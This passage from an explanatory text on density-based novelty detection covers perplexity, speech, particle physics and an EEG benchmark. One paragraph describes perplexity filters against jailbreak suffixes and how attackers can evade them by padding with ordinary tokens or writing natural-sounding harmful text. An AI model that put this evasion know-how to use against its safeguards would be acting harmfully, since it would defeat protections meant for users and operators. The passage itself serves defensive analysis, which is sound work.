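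In the features of real networks, keeping only the most useful directions improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required novel examples, and directions chosen for one novel dataset made detection worse on others. This problem affects pixel densities at least as much, since most pixel variation has nothing to do with what an image shows.

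The paper also distinguishes outliers from novel inputs, because a rare example from the familiar source can have a low density.

### Perplexity and text

Most language models are autoregressive models of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Since longer texts have more factors in the product, they nearly always have lower probabilities. A threshold on the total log probability would flag long documents and accept short ones almost regardless of content. The usual remedy is to average over the n tokens, which gives the perplexity:

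perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n | earlier tokens)]).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts the text as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is roughly the text equivalent of bits per dimension for images, and flagging high perplexity is the same as flagging a low average log probability per token.

Averaging over tokens removes the direct effect of length, but short texts still have more variable scores. Suppose that the negative log-probability of a token in ordinary text has a mean of 3 nats (a perplexity of 20) and a standard deviation of 3 nats, and that tokens vary independently. A threshold of 4 nats (a perplexity of 55) would then flag about 15% of ordinary 10-token texts but only about one in 2,300 ordinary 100-token texts. A filter tested on long documents could therefore raise far more false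 alarms on short questions than expected. Setting separate thresholds for different lengths would correct this.

Common phrasing causes the same trouble in text as smooth backgrounds do in images. Greetings, legal boilerplate and repeated words are easy to predict wherever they come from. A model trained on medical notes might assign lower perplexity to a polite letter about an insurance claim than to a genuine note full of drug names and abbreviations. Novel text can also have low perplexity because its entropy is low. If every digit is a token, a string of random digits has a perplexity close to 10 once the model predicts only digits, which is lower than the 20 in the example for ordinary prose. Dividing by the probability under a general language model can remove some of this advantage, as the background ratio of Ren and colleagues does for images and DNA.

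Perplexity can also be used to filter prompts sent to a chatbot. Some automated attacks add a string of apparently meaningless tokens that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Such strings can have a very high perplexity, but so can ordinary text with spelling mistakes, unusual names, fragments of computer code or a language that is rare in the training data. The threshold has to be high enough to accept such ordinary text, or the filter will reject legitimate users.

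In a long prompt, ordinary tokens can mask the high perplexity of an added string. Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 to 200 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 33, which would pass the threshold of 55. Scoring the prompt in blocks of 20 tokens would expose the added string, but it also gives each prompt 11 chances to trigger a false alarm. If the blocks are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 10% of ordinary prompts of that length would be flagged. An adversary can also write or search for harmful text that reads naturally and therefore has a high likelihood.

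### Mispronounced speech

In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a speech generator's density could reveal mispronounced sounds. They used F5-TTS, a continuous normalizing flow that turns text into speech and was trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings. They tested it on 5,180 utterances by 78 children aged 6 to 11, with expert notes on what each child actually said. For each speech sound, they estimated the log density of that part of the recording, given the rest as context.

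The log density had an AUROC of 0.641. Comparing it with a second score computed under different conditions, as in a likelihood ratio, raised this only to 0.668. In one example, involving the vowel in "cat", a mispronunciation received a higher likelihood than the correct sound, and only pure noise was easy to distinguish from correct speech. Cao and colleagues suggest that the likelihood mostly reflects whether a sound fits smoothly into a stretch of human speech, which a wrong vowel does almost as well as the right one.

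The shape of the path from recording to noise was more informative. The flow's training encourages straight paths, so the researchers measured how much each path bent. The amount of bending had an AUROC of 0.516 by itself but 0.738 as a relative score. A method based on speech recognition reached 0.915. Recognition models learn to tell speech sounds apart, which is what matters here, whereas a density also has to account for everything else in the recording.

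### Searches for new particles

Particle physicists use novelty detection to look for collisions that known physics doesn't explain. Duarte and colleagues warn that densities can fail on such data because directions with little variation dominate the likelihood. Under a normal model, moving a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 by 3 units from its mean lowers the log density by 4.5 nats, while moving one with a standard deviation of 0.01 by just 0.1 lowers it by 50. If the second measurement mostly reflects detector noise, the score depends heavily on variation of no physical interest.

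Unimportant directions can also make a novel collision look familiar, for the same reason that points inside the Gaussian shell score highly. If a novel collision were exactly average in 100 such directions, its log density would gain 50 nats over that of a typical ordinary collision, and it would lose only 4.5 nats by being three standard deviations out in the direction that matters.

One remedy is to compress the data with an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a shorter code, and fit the density to the codes. Another is to train the flow with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so tiny differences in low-variance directions have little effect. Duarte and colleagues report that such methods can detect anomalies better than an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

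A method similar to Scott and Blanchard's lets physicists train a classifier without labelling individual collisions, even if they have no batch that is free of new particles. Suppose that two batches contain different shares of new particles, α₁ and α₂, with α₁ the larger. If r(x) is the density of new-particle collisions divided by that of ordinary ones, the ratio between the batches' densities is

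[1 − α₁ + α₁ r(x)] / [1 − α₂ + α₂ r(x)].

This rises with r(x), so a classifier that separates the two batches also ranks collisions by how likely they are to involve a new particle. The two batches must otherwise follow the same distributions, or the classifier will learn some unrelated difference between them.

### Brain recordings

The 2026 benchmark *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* gives the clearest evidence on when the method succeeds or fails. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The researchers trained a continuous flow on two-second segments of hospital recordings, each with 19 channels and 100 readings a second per channel. Each segment has 3,800 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image.

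The novel inputs were test recordings altered in ways that could happen in practice, such as connecting electrodes in the wrong order or using the wrong filter. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, and for one of three changes of reference electrode. The last column uses features from a classifier trained to recognise abnormal recordings, while the other columns use the flow.

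| Change to the recording | Log density | Typicality | Density of states | Latent noise | Mahalanobis distance on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.851 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 | 0.775 |
| Sampled at 200 readings a second | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 | 0.654 |
| Activity below 8 Hz reduced | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 | 0.285 |
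| Activity above 15 Hz reduced | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.541 |

The model, number of dimensions and representation are the same in every test, so the kind of novelty must explain why the AUROC of the log density ranges from 0.950 to 0.016. Filtering out fast activity smooths the signal, and so does sampling it faster while keeping the same number of readings. Both changes raised the density, and the segments with the highest densities were completely flat. On a second set of recordings, the AUROC for filtering out fast activity was even lower, at 0.007.

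The log density is good at detecting changes that break a relationship between channels. The original recordings measure each channel against the average of all 19, so the channels add up to zero at every moment. Changing the reference generally makes the sum nonzero, which probably explains why the density falls. Shuffling the channels preserves the sum but puts signals in the wrong places, for example by moving eye blinks to the back of the head.

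Using features instead of raw signals changed which novel inputs the detector missed. The Mahalanobis distance was much better than the flow's log density at detecting faster sampling, but worse at detecting the removal of slow activity. More training data didn't help the log density, which got worse at detecting faster sampling as the training set grew.

The latent-noise test performed best on every change in the table. Its inventors include both researchers who created the benchmark, but they chose the threshold and settings without using novel examples. On the second set of recordings, density of states narrowly beat it on several changes.

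The benchmark also tests Bishop's question of whether novelty predicts unreliable outputs. A classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal was right 80.5% of the time on the original segments. When the researchers added an equal number of segments sampled at 200 readings a second, overall accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the added ones, barely better than guessing. Rejecting segments that failed the latent-noise test restored accuracy to 80.7% on the rest, while rejecting those on which the classifier was unsure raised it only to 69.3%. Using both checks raised accuracy to 84.1%, but the system then classified only 43.7% of the segments.
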